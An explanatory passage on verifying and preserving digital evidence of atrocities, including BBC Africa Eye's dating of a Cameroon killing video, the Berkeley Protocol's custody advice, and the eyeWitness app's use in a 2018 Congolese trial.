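In 2018, BBC Africa Eye, the BBC's investigative unit for Africa, located and dated an unsigned video of soldiers shooting two women and two young children, which Cameroon's government had dismissed as fake. The team matched a ridge in the background to the hills near Zelevet in northern Cameroon. They used buildings that appeared in some satellite pictures but not others to date the killings to between November 2014 and February 2016, then used shadows to narrow that to between 20 March and 5 April 2015. A military court later sentenced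 four soldiers to ten years in prison.

A signature would have saved the BBC some of this work, especially on the date, but it would not have identified the soldiers. Checks like these take skilled people weeks, and a newsroom with a hundred videos from one explosion can't do them for every clip. Signatures help it decide which files to examine first.

Custody records connect the file in court to the one someone collected. The Berkeley Protocol, a guide to online investigations from the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office, advises investigators to hash material when they collect it and to log who handles it afterwards.

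eyeWitness to Atrocities, a project that the International Bar Association launched in 2015, combines capture and custody. Its phone app records the time and location from several sources, such as satellites, mobile masts and nearby Wi-Fi networks, and calculates a hash of each picture. The user sends the file to a secure server, where eyeWitness keeps the original and a record of access to it. If a court needs the picture, the organisation can explain how the system works and who has handled the file.

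In September 2018, a military court in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity for attacks on the villages of Kamananga and Lumenje in 2012. The evidence included photographs taken with the app, which no trial had used before. The app came out three years after the attacks, so its timestamps could date the lawyers' work but not the killings. The photographs could help the court trust what investigators had found at the sites, but the court needed survivors' testimony to connect that evidence to the two men.
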